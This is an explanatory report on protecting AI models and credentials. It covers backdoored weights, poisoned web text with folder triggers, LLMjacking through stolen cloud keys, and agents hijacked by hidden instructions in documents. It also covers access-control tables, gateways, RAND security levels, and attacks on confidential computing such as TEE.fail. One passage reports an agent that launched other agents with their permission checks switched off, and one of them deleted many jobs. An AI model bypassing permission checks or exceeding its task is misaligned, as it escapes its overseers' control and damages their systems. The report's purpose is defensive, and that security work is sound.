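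Signing the model file doesn't help here, because the file never changes. To detect the change, the hospital could regularly recompute the hash from the weights in memory or ask the model questions with known answers. Reloading the model from a clean file would normally remove the altered weights, but it wouldn't remove an intruder who still controls the machine.

### Why a spy would tamper

A spy who wants a model's capabilities is usually better off stealing it, which requires access only once. A backdoor stays in a model the victim controls, so investigators may find and study it, and retraining may remove it. Tampering makes sense when the spy wants something a copy can't provide, such as a continuing supply of information or influence over the victim's decisions.

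Altered instructions could make an assistant leak what its users tell it. A backdoor in a security filter, like the one in Lelle's experiment, could let a spy's messages through for months. The folder trigger would be especially useful because the spy could publish poisoned text on the web and wait for an agent at the target company to run the command, without first breaking into the company's network. The model would behave normally almost everywhere else.

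Poisoning web pages is also slow, because the pages have no effect until a developer collects them and trains a new model, and the developer's filters may remove them. A state group that wants a company's documents has quicker methods, such as the email rule that UNC6508 used against medical researchers.

There is very little public evidence that governments tamper with companies' models. In the attacks on AI software components that Google Threat Intelligence Group described in May 2026, the intruders wanted access and money rather than control over a model's answers. The closest publicly discussed case may be the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. Some researchers suspect that it publishes huge numbers of articles partly so that AI models will absorb them. The intent is disputed, and such an effort would aim to influence chatbots in general rather than attack one company.

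Errors caused by a well-designed backdoor would be hard to tell from ordinary ones. If the hospital's model confused two drugs with similar names, staff would probably correct the summary and blame the model. They would have little reason to suspect an attack unless the same mistake kept happening.

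## Controlling who may call, copy or change a model

Anyone who can call a model can use it and collect its answers, anyone who can read its files can copy the weights, and anyone who can change those files can plant a backdoor. Someone who can grant permissions can give themselves all three kinds of access. The central rule of access control for models is that one identity should rarely combine permissions to call, read, change and grant.

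The rule limits the damage from a stolen credential, because a thief can do only what the credential's owner could. It also makes misuse easier to spot, since a program that only calls a model normally wouldn't try to read the model's files.

The power to grant permissions is the hardest to restrict, because some other permissions have the same effect. Sysdig, which sells intrusion detection tools, described attackers who found AWS credentials in public storage buckets and raised their privileges in under ten minutes by inserting code into a Lambda function, a small program that AWS runs with its own permissions. They then acted through 19 identities, used the victim's models on Bedrock and started GPU machines to train models.

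Other attackers abused a permission to create tokens for service accounts, which are identities for programs. According to The Hacker News, this gave them temporary credentials for more powerful accounts. A company listing who can grant permissions therefore has to include everyone who can edit a privileged program, issue tokens for another identity, or choose which identity a new job runs under.

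### Permissions for the hospital's three models

The hypothetical hospital could divide the powers like this. "None" means no permission unless someone approves an exception for a particular task.

| Who or what | Closed model for letters | Patient-notes model | Drug-discovery model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and office staff | Only through the letter software | Only through the notes software | None |
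| Researchers | None | None | Call |
| Letter software | Call | None | None |
| Notes software | None | Call | None |
| Machines that run the model | The provider's responsibility | Read | Read |
| Engineers | Call a test setup; edit draft instructions | Call a test version; edit the training code | Call a test version; edit the training code |
| Training jobs | None | Read the public model and the tuning notes; save a new adapter to a holding area | Read the laboratory data; save a new model to a holding area |
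| Release program | Change the live instructions | Copy an approved adapter into live storage | Copy an approved model into live storage |
| Automated agents | Call, up to a daily limit | None | None |
| Cloud administrators | Grant | Grant | Grant |

Researchers lose the most convenience because they can no longer download the drug-discovery model. But a thief who steals a login from a researcher's laptop can no longer get the weights either. A researcher who needs the weights, perhaps to study how the model works, can get permission to read them for a few hours, with the reason recorded.

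Engineers can't write to live storage, but they can edit the code that a training job runs, and that job can read patient notes. A malicious engineer could make the job copy the notes somewhere else. A second engineer should therefore review each change to the training code before it runs.

The release program breaks the rule slightly, since it has to read a new model to copy it. The hospital can limit it to reading the holding area and writing to live storage, and let nobody log in to it. Administrators could still give themselves any permission in the table. They should use a separate account for administration, and every permission they grant should trigger an alert to someone outside their team. Requiring two people to approve access to weights is stricter, and suits models valuable enough to justify the delay.

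### Credentials that expire

Many programs still prove their identity with a long-lived key stored in a file. A cloud platform can instead give each program its own identity. The platform can identify the machine or job it started, so it can confirm the program's identity to a credential service, which returns a credential that lasts perhaps an hour. The program requests a new one before the old one expires. Developers never handle a key, so they can't paste one into their code by mistake.

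Expiry alone gives limited protection against attackers who use stolen credentials quickly. *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which the security company Entro deliberately leaked AWS keys, and one attacker's script used a key less than ten minutes after it became public. A one-hour credential stolen at a random moment has half an hour left on average, which is enough time for a script like that to use it.

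The larger benefit of temporary credentials is that one left in a two-year-old code repository or a forgotten backup is useless, while a long-lived key found there may still work. Attackers who gain brief access can also make it last by creating new keys, as The Hacker News reports some LLMjackers did. A company that adopts temporary credentials should therefore also forbid most identities from creating permanent ones.

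### Multi-factor sign-in

Multi-factor sign-in often uses a code from a phone as the second proof, and a thief can steal that code if someone types it into a fake website. According to Sugue, Google and Mandiant recommend phishing-resistant methods. These use a passkey or a small hardware device that responds only to the genuine site's address.

Even these methods protect only the sign-in itself. The LLMjacking group UNC6993 set up a page that posed as a portal for a group of language-model users and asked visitors to go to the real service and paste in their session data. That data contained an active access token, so the attackers didn't need to pass the sign-in checks the visitors had already completed.

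Device-code phishing works similarly. The victim enters a code on a genuine sign-in page and unknowingly approves the attacker's device. CrowdStrike saw monthly attempts rise 15-fold over six months in 2026. A company can switch off device-code sign-in if its staff don't need it. Shorter sessions, and tokens that work only on the employee's own device, also reduce what a thief gets.

An API key normally requires no second factor, because a program can't approve a sign-in on a phone. A hospital where every employee signs in with a hardware device could still have the API key for its closed model stolen from a configuration file.

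### Bans, private routes and quotas

Cloud customers can set rules, which AWS calls service control policies, that apply to every account in their organisation, whatever permissions each account has. The hospital could use one to block every model except the one that writes its letters, and every region except the one where it operates. An intruder who became an administrator of the letter software's account still couldn't call other models or use other regions. The rule doesn't restrict the organisation's central management account, so the hospital should run no software there and give very few people access to it.

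Such a ban is almost no burden in accounts that don't use AI, and it would have protected the LLMjacking victims whose attackers switched on services the company had never activated. In accounts that do use AI, the ban needs maintenance because engineers have to request a change before trying a new model.

A private network endpoint gives a company's machines a route to the model service that doesn't cross the public internet. The endpoint alone doesn't block anyone, but the company can add a rule that refuses requests arriving by any other route, so a stolen key won't work from another network. The rule doesn't stop an intruder who is already on one of the company's machines, like the attacker Mandiant traced to a victim's own cloud addresses.

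Quotas limit how many requests an identity or account can make. Suppose the hospital needs at most 60 letters a minute and sets its quota at that rate. An attacker could make 120 requests in two minutes, compared with nearly 200,000 in the May 2026 case. At the earlier estimate of just over two cents a request, those requests would cost less than $3 instead of $4,500.

The attacker could get around this if the quota applied separately to each model in each region. Ten models in five regions would have 50 quotas, allowing 180,000 requests an hour at a cost of about $4,000. Banning unused models and regions removes 49 of them and cuts the cost to about $80 an hour. The hospital should also set a limit for the whole account, because an attacker could otherwise get a fresh allowance with each new service account, a method Google calls "burn and rotate".

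Thieves seem to take quotas into account. In an LLMjacking case from the ATLAS catalogue, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, attackers used a program to check stolen keys in bulk and find out which models were available and whether any quotas applied.

A spending alert warns the company when its bill passes a set amount, but billing figures often arrive several hours after the use. At $100,000 a day, the rate in some of Google's cases, an alert that arrives eight hours late comes after about $33,000 in charges. A spending cap that stops the service gives stronger protection, though it may rely on the same delayed figures. Many cloud budgets only send alerts unless the customer configures them to do more.

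### Logs of model calls

The most useful basic log records who called which model, when, from where, and the length of the request and answer, but it doesn't need to include their text. Shivam (2026) explains in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that a sudden increase in requests, an unfamiliar region, a model the company doesn't normally use, or activity at night can be signs of theft. Each request may look normal by itself, so the company has to look for patterns across requests.

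Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) describes a rule that raises an alert when someone uses a long-lived key to list the available models and then call one within 15 minutes. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, says this combination is unusual because most legitimate programs on Bedrock use short-lived credentials. The rule works only if the attacker lists the models first. CrowdStrike's account of the May 2026 case doesn't mention that step, so the rule might have missed that attack.

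The hospital has to record each read of the storage bucket to notice someone copying the drug-discovery model. AWS customers have to turn this logging on. Once only the serving machines and the release program normally read the bucket, a download by anyone else is worth investigating immediately.

### The May 2026 case, stage by stage

Several of these controls would have interrupted the May 2026 attack before the attacker received a single answer.

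| What the attacker did | What could have stopped it | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained a long-lived key | Temporary credentials, so that no such key existed | A scan for exposed keys, if the key leaked through code |
| Looked up the account and tested whether the key could start machines | A rule refusing requests from outside the company's network | An alert when an identity first tries to start machines |
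| Called a model and received errors | An organisation-wide ban on unused models, which would have made the later steps pointless | An alert on failed calls to a model nobody uses |
| Created a temporary session with full administrator rights | Narrow permissions on the original identity, or a second factor for all administrative actions | An alert on every new administrator session |
| Submitted the form needed to use the models | A rule letting only a central team activate models | An alert on any unapproved activation |
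| Sent nearly 200,000 requests | A low quota, which would have limited the number | An alert on the sudden rise in requests |

Banning unused models looks like the most worthwhile control. The provider's error message shows that nobody had completed the form for that model, so the company probably wasn't using it in this account, and a ban wouldn't have inconvenienced anyone. A ban also doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the key was stolen. It would have to block activating the model as well as calling it, and the attacker's administrator rights must not allow them to change the ban.

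Narrow permissions on the stolen identity would have prevented the LLMjacking. They would also have stopped the attacker from creating new identities or reading storage, including any model files there, which the identity's full administrator rights might have allowed.

A spending alert would almost certainly have come too late, since the flood lasted only two minutes before throttling. An alert on the number of requests could have arrived during the flood, but a person would hardly have had time to read it and revoke the key, so only an automatic cut-off would have been fast enough. Defenders could have acted earlier on the errors and the activation form, but CrowdStrike doesn't report how long before the flood these occurred. It may have been only minutes if the attacker moved as fast as the intruders in Sysdig's case.

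Google and Mandiant advise companies to treat any unauthorised activation of a language-model service as a critical security incident, according to Sugue. That advice fits this case well because the attacker couldn't use the models without the activation, and a company that rarely activates new models would get very few false alarms.

### Gateways as high-privilege systems

A gateway breaks the rule about separate powers more easily than most software because it can collect keys for every model a company uses. Microsoft (2026) recommends treating gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores", where Tier 0 is its term for systems that could give an intruder control of everything else, such as the servers that manage employees' identities.

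The hospital's gateway needs permission to call the closed model and the notes model, but not to read either model's files, change the notes adapter or start training jobs. Where the cloud service accepts temporary credentials, the gateway can use its own program identity and hold no permanent provider keys.

Other providers may accept only a permanent key. Microsoft advises keeping such keys in a managed secret store, a service that releases them to approved programs and records each release. A secret store would have made the keys harder to steal in the attack on the LiteLLM gateway. An intruder who controls a gateway can still request any key the gateway is allowed to use, but the store's records would show which keys the company had to replace.

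Each team should get its own virtual key with a spending limit. If a key leaks, the thief can spend no more than that team's limit, and the company can cancel the key without interrupting other teams. The limit doesn't restrict someone who steals the provider's key.

Only a few named people should be able to administer a gateway, and they should have to use multi-factor sign-in and a private network. Developers who send requests through it don't need to see its keys or change its settings. Microsoft recommends keeping the management pages off the public internet and giving the gateway's database account access only to the tables it needs.

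Blocking outbound traffic is particularly effective on a gateway, because a gateway normally needs to contact only a few services. The LiteLLM intruders had several routes for sending out the stolen keys and would switch to another if one failed. A firewall that permits connections only to the model providers and other approved services would have blocked most of these routes, whichever program made the connection. Microsoft also advises monitoring DNS queries, since attackers can hide small amounts of data in them, such as a key.

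### Replacing every key after a breach

After a gateway breach, the hospital should first disconnect the compromised gateway, keeping a copy for investigators, and build a clean one from trusted software. It should replace the keys only after that, because hidden code like that in the RAGFlow case would capture the new keys too.

It should then issue new provider keys to the clean gateway and revoke the old ones at the provider. If the attackers are already using the old keys, the hospital should revoke them immediately, even though its letters will stop for a while. It should also replace the master key, the database password, the administrators' passwords and every virtual key, because the attackers may have copied them all. Any login keys the attackers added to the server will disappear with the old machine, unless someone copies its settings to the new one.

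On AWS, deactivating a long-lived key doesn't end temporary sessions already created with it. If the victim in May had deactivated only the stolen key, the attacker's administrator session could have continued until it expired. A company also has to deny all permissions to the identity behind the session, then check the logs for users, keys and service accounts the attacker may have created.

All of this goes much faster if the company already has a list of its keys that shows what each one can do and which programs depend on it. Virtual keys also help, because the hospital can replace the provider's key without changing the applications. A practice run would show whether the list is complete before a gap in it disrupts anyone's letters.

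### Weaknesses of these controls

Attackers in CrowdStrike's data most often got into AI systems by using a valid account. An attacker who uses a researcher's login from the researcher's own laptop during working hours is hard to distinguish from the researcher. One who sends only a few requests, or reads one file that the researcher is allowed to read, may stay within every limit. Narrow permissions still help because they reduce what the attacker can reach, even if nobody notices the intrusion.

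Logs that include the text of prompts and answers would help investigators. Without that text, the hospital might know that a thief sent 400 requests through the notes software but not which patients they concerned. However, the saved text is also a target and may include passwords that staff pasted in by mistake, so permission to read it is almost a fifth power to control.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the basic record of every call for a long time and the full text for a few days, in separate storage that neither the applications nor their engineers can read. If nobody noticed an intrusion within those few days, investigators would lose the text of its calls. UNC6508 spent years inside medical research networks, so this is a real loss, but years of stored prompts would also have been very valuable to the group.

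Quotas can block legitimate work. A hospital normally limited to 60 letters a minute might need to contact 20,000 patients in a morning after a drug recall, which would take more than five and a half hours at that rate. Someone could raise the limit for the day, but only if they are at work and know about it. A thief can also use up the quota, causing the hospital's own letters to fail. Separate quotas for urgent and routine work reduce the damage but add settings to maintain.

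Automated agents are the hardest case because many act with the rights of the person who started them. An engineer's agent may be able to do everything the engineer can, including things the task doesn't require. If a document contains hidden instructions to copy a file and the agent follows them, the request still passes the access checks because it is permitted and comes from a valid identity, and the log may record it under the engineer's name.

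The hospital can give each agent its own identity and a credential that covers one task and expires when the task ends. NHIMG, a site that sells courses on program identities, says practice is moving in this direction. The credential limits what a hijacked agent can reach, but it doesn't show whether an instruction came from the engineer or from the document. An agent that needs to read patient notes for its task can still leak them. The hospital can also require a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, such as replacing a live model.

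Agents also create more activity to check. CrowdStrike says AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many detection leads as people do. A lead is something for an analyst to examine, so the figure doesn't show that agents attack more often. But unusual behaviour by a legitimate agent can take up time that defenders need for a real intruder.

### How many companies follow these practices

Most of the available measurements come from companies that sell fixes for the problems they measure. Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring, reported in October 2024 that about 60% of permanent AWS identities had an access key more than a year old. The figure comes from its customers' systems rather than a questionnaire, so it is fairly good evidence of what companies do. But Datadog's customers may not be typical, the figure covers all cloud use rather than AI alone, and practice may have changed since.

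IBM, which sells security products, reported in July 2025 that 13% of the organisations in its annual study of data breaches had suffered a breach of an AI model or application. Of those, 97% said they lacked proper AI access controls. The study covered about 600 organisations, so the 97% represents fewer than 80 of them. It also doesn't measure how much the controls help, because IBM gave no matching figure for organisations whose AI systems had not been breached, and most of those may have lacked the controls too.

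Entro's experiment measures how fast attackers act rather than companies' habits. Entro sells software for managing program identities, and its fastest case is not an average. The result is still consistent with the ten-minute intrusion Sysdig reported, and both suggest that a company can't rely on finding a leaked key before a thief does.

### Official guidance in late 2026

The United States has plenty of general guidance on access control but has not finished the AI-specific versions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal government's security standards, lists separation of duties and least privilege in SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls. Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its work requires. Both principles apply unchanged to the hospital's models.

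NIST's Cyber AI Profile adapts its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published the first preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, in December 2025. NIST describes three aims: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and countering attacks that use AI. Only the first directly concerns access to a company's models. Public comments closed in January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments".

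The new name follows a presidential order from September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order also renamed NIST's control overlays for AI, but older documents keep their original titles.

An overlay adapts controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue to a particular kind of system, so it can be more specific than the Profile. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five uses that the planned overlays would cover: adapting and using generative models, using and fine-tuning predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The hospital would need at least the first three. As of 20 October 2026, NIST listed a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models, but no public draft of any overlay. The outline dates from January and would apply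 mainly to the drug-discovery model. There was no outline yet for agents, the area where the hospital has the least experience.

In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report that classifies attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with an emphasis on agents. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The report is meant to give other standards a common vocabulary, so it won't settle which permissions a hospital's agent should have.

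MITRE continually revises its ATLAS catalogue, which is already in use. Besides attack techniques, it lists mitigations such as controlling access to stored and production models, limiting the number of queries and recording how people use a model. These match the main controls in this area, but they are brief recommendations, so a company still has to decide who gets which permission and how low to set a quota.

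Companies that already follow another standard may not need to start again. The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, links 51 weaknesses of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's and ATLAS. The hospital could use it to find which of its existing rules apply to a model, then check whether anyone has applied them to the gateway and the storage bucket.

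## Protecting weights from a compromised server or administrator

Permissions protect a model only while the machines and people that enforce them can be trusted. An intruder who takes over the server running a model can read whatever the server reads, and an administrator can often change the rules or switch off the alerts. Encrypting the weights doesn't fully solve this, because a chip needs the decrypted values to calculate an answer. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are generally far too slow for large language models. The owner can therefore only limit the number of places where the weights are readable and make those places harder to reach.

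### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 study, RAND proposed five security levels (SL), one for each class of attacker it defined. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor sign-in; a log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers; encryption keys in a dedicated system; tests by outside experts |
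| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Very few people able to copy weights; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state groups, in most of their standard operations | Confidential computing; output limits built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | Stored weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

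A layer counts as independent if it should still protect the weights after every other layer has failed.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. At that level, any copy of the weights not serving users sits on a network with no outside connection, and even approved staff can't carry much data out of the room. There is also no backup method for recovering a lost key. Copies that serve users are harder to protect because they have to be online. RAND recommended developing sealed devices that would run these copies behind a very narrow interface.

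The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore informed estimates, and RAND presents them as a rough guide rather than a standard. Others have since started writing a standard for the highest level, SL5. Its first version, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026), is meant for AI data centres and tries to limit lost productivity.

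### Which levels AI companies have reached

AI companies rarely say which of these levels they meet. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk that May, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that some were well below SL2. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working towards SL5, but this was a personal estimate and is now 18 months old. Thiergart also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which SL2 forbids.

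Anthropic has published more than most and uses its own security scale. The egress controls it announced with Claude Opus 4 are part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The standard is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. RAND's list for SL3 is similar.

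In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says the standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. It lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, and a fresh sign-in every hour for powerful cloud accounts. Caveats on six of the ten are blacked out in the public version, which doesn't show which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls are complete.

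One critic doubts that Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres hold the weights. These teams could have physical access to the machines, which a criminal group would struggle to get. The critic's reading of the standard seems fair, but nothing published shows whether the weights would be safe from them.

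Anthropic's later documents describe stronger security mostly as a goal, and as of August 2026 the company did not claim to stop the attackers that RAND's SL4 is meant for. Explaining version 3 of its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that one company acting alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve strong protection against misuse by states. The policy recommends that the whole industry reach SL4 and guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic has also set a deadline of 1 July 2027 to complete most of a list of security improvements.

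### Encryption and approval by two people

Encrypting a stored model protects it from someone who steals the disk or copies the encrypted file. But encryption doesn't help if the storage service automatically decrypts the file for anyone with permission to read it, as many cloud services do. Requiring a separate permission to use the key gives more protection. For SL2, RAND recommends keeping all keys in a key management system, which has its own rules about who can use them. If a thief stole a researcher's login at the hypothetical hospital, and that login couldn't use the key, the thief could download the drug-discovery model but not read it.

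An administrator who controls both the storage and the keys can decrypt the weights, so the owner can require a second person to approve any release of the key. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people approve each full copy of the weights, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. It also recommends allowing no more than 20 people to make copies.

People can approve the software that is allowed to read the weights, but they can't approve every read, because the machines that run a model may restart at night and reload it automatically. RAND's SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before the change takes effect. Without the wait, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a malicious change from one and approve it from the other overnight.

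Reviewers also have to notice when harmless-looking code could leak the model. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which someone could call repeatedly until they had all the weights.

AI agents complicate these rules, and Thiergart argues for treating models as a new kind of insider. rud.is describes an incident from Anthropic's risk report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started others with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic discovered these agents only because one of them deleted many other jobs. The company believes that agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Nothing suggests that the agents touched any weights. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping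 the checks.

### One encrypted file, from storage to the graphics processor

Approval rules don't stop someone who controls the server while it is running the model. Confidential computing is meant to stop such an attacker by running a program in a protected part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read.

Suppose the hospital wants to run its drug-discovery model this way on a rented server. The server starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor computes a hash of the software loaded into it. The processor puts the hash in a report and signs it with a secret key that only genuine processors should have. This signed report is called an attestation, and the graphics processor produces one too. The hospital's key service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. If both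 checks pass, the service sends the model's decryption key, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it.

The virtual machine then downloads the encrypted model, decrypts it and passes it to the graphics processor. The table shows who could read the weights at each point.

| Where the weights are | On an ordinary server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anyone who has the file and can use the key | Only approved software, if the key service releases the key to nothing else |
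| Network | Nobody without the key | Nobody without the key |
| The server's main memory | The server's administrators | Software inside the protected virtual machine |
| The connection to the graphics processor | Anyone who can tap it | Nobody outside the protected area |
| The graphics processor's memory | Software with enough control of the chip, or someone probing the hardware | Approved software, or someone probing the hardware |
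| The circuits that do the calculation | The chip itself | The chip itself |

Graphics memory is the largest remaining gap. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that Nvidia's confidential computing controls which programs can read this memory but leaves its contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who could read the memory hardware directly would therefore get the unencrypted weights.

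The protected virtual machine has its own administrator, who works for the hospital rather than the cloud provider. If that person can log in, they can copy the weights from inside. RAND therefore recommends that the protected area run only signed code that experts have checked, and that this code release nothing but the model's answers. Attestation also can't rule out flaws in approved software. If the hospital approved a program with a flaw like LiteLLM's, an attacker could break in after the program passed the check.

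Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements of a roughly 10–20% slowdown from confidential computing, and write that most models still run without it. If a model is spread over many machines, a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection, and the network between racks may need separate encryption.

### Attacks on confidential computing

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack uses a device made from ordinary electronic parts that cost less than $1,000. An attacker places the device between a memory module and its slot, where it records the encrypted data passing through. Intel (2025) explains that the researchers built a dictionary matching encrypted patterns to predictable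 values. They used the dictionary to recover secret keys.

The most damaging keys the researchers recovered were those that sign attestations, which let an attacker make an unprotected machine look protected. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, reports that the researchers forged an Intel attestation containing nonsensical software hashes, and Intel's checking system gave it the highest trust rating. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's attestation, because attackers can run AI programs that appear protected but aren't. If the hospital's key service accepted a forged report, it would send the model's key to the attacker.

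TEE.fail requires physical access to a server and control of the core of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts the time needed at three minutes, while the forum post puts it at about 15. A cloud provider's administrators may already control the operating system, which makes that requirement less of an obstacle, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers even then.

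The attacker may not need to touch the victim's server. They could buy a server of the same type, extract its signing key and use that key to request the model. A key service can prevent this by also checking that the request comes from a machine the owner has approved. An attacker would then have to reach one of the approved machines. The forum post quotes similar advice from the researchers behind an earlier attack, who recommended against letting just anyone add a trusted machine.

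AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it will not mitigate the problem because its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel took the same position, as it had for WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on older Intel servers published a few weeks earlier.

These replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but many customers understand the product differently. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* criticises companies large and small for exaggerating what the technology can do. A customer who wants protection from the company that owns the building can't ignore physical access. In 2024, RAND had already made protection against physical attacks a condition of using confidential computing for weights, and noted that the versions for graphics processors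 didn't have it.

Other attacks need no hardware device. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD processors used a weak check on updates to their microcode, the lowest level of their software. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, this allowed malicious updates that undermined the protected area. The attacker needed administrator rights on the server, which is the kind of access confidential computing is meant to defend against. AMD could fix this flaw with an update. The blog also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by watching patterns in encrypted memory.

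The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack, and that software countermeasures would probably be expensive. Confidential computing still makes theft harder for an administrator who works remotely and can't open the server. It offers much less protection from a cloud company that wants the weights, or from a government that can send someone into the building.

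### CloakLM

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is a lower-overhead defence for weights in graphics memory. It scatters the weights instead of encrypting them, so someone who copies the memory gets the pieces in the wrong order.

The software that runs a model usually places its layers in order in large continuous blocks, so a thief with a raw copy of the memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across 2-megabyte pages at random locations in memory. It also fills the connection between the server and the graphics processor with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone using that connection to copy the memory. The model's software keeps a map of the pages, so the model's answers don't change.

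Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker is in the same data centre but outside the system running the model. The attacker might have tapped the connection to the graphics processor, or might control a neighbouring server or graphics processor that can reach its memory. The researchers also assume that the server's operating system and drivers are trustworthy. CloakLM therefore offers no protection against a malicious administrator or an attacker who has compromised the server, because either could read the map.

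They tested it on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and found no measurable slowdown in answering requests. Loading took 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 36 seconds longer for the largest, and scattering the pages added 1.5 to 3 seconds. The pages can also move again while the model is running. Moving them about once every 1,000 steps had a negligible effect, but moving them much more often slowed the model.

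In one test, Jain and colleagues copied the graphics memory using an existing attack called TunnelS, then tried different orderings of the memory pages until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours when CloakLM was off, but couldn't rebuild even a 64-megabyte model in that time when it was on. A 64-megabyte model fills 32 pages, which can be ordered in more than 10^35 ways.

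The other test used Hermes, an attack that reconstructs a model from the traffic between the server and the graphics processor. Jain and colleagues did not have the hardware to record this traffic, so they simulated the recordings in software. They attacked a small network of a type used for images, which sorts inputs into two classes, not a language model. Shuffling the layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

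These tests don't show how CloakLM would fare against an attacker who knew about it. A thief might not have to try every order, because the numbers on a page could reveal which layer it came from. The risk is greatest for fine-tuned versions of public models. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so someone who stole the scrambled patient-notes model could probably match most pages to the public original. The meaningless traffic is also a weak defence by itself, because it only increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

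Jain and colleagues aim to make theft harder, not impossible. They consider CloakLM successful if rebuilding a stolen model takes more effort than training an equivalent one. An eight-hour test is far too short to establish that for a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

### Who needs these protections

A frontier developer that runs closed weights in other companies' data centres has the best reason to pay for these protections. Its model is valuable enough for a state to target, and it depends on buildings and staff it doesn't control. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects the problem to get worse as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. Anthropic also expects that closing off other ways to copy a model's abilities will make stealing the weights more attractive.

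The cost is still considerable. If confidential computing made running models 10–20% more expensive, a developer that spent $1 billion a year running them would pay an extra $100 million to $200 million, about what RAND's sources estimated for training a leading model in 2024. The expense makes more sense for a developer's most capable model than for an older one that free models already match.

Slower research may be a bigger drawback for developers than the price of the chips. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, which SL3 doesn't allow outside an isolated network. Strict limits could hold back safety research. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Thiergart says compartmentalising information as strictly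 as American intelligence programmes do would slow companies too much, and government security clearances take too long. A developer could reduce the conflict between security and research by letting most researchers work on smaller models and restricting access to the strongest one.

The extra chip time would cost the hospital little. One A100 at $3.95 an hour costs about $34,600 a year, so an overhead of 10–20% would add $3,500 to $6,900. The extra work for engineers is a bigger burden. Each time they update the server's software, they have to add its new hash to the approved list, or the key service won't release the key and the model won't start. They also can't log in to the protected machine to diagnose failures. Most hospitals couldn't staff RAND's higher security levels, since SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people and SL4 for about 100.

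A thief who wants the drug-discovery model is also much more likely to steal a researcher's login than to open a server in Amazon's data centre. The hospital would gain most from requiring a separate permission for the encryption key and a second person's approval for any download. Both measures are cheap and slow down work only when someone needs the weights. Confidential computing might be more useful for the patient-notes model, because it would also protect the notes while the model processes them.

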